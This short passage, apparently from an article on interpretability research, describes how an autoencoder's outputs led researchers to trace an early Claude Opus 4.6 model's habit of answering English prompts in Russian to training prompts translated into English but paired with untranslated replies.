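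Their strongest case relied on evidence that people can check without trusting the autoencoder. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data for a cause, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.
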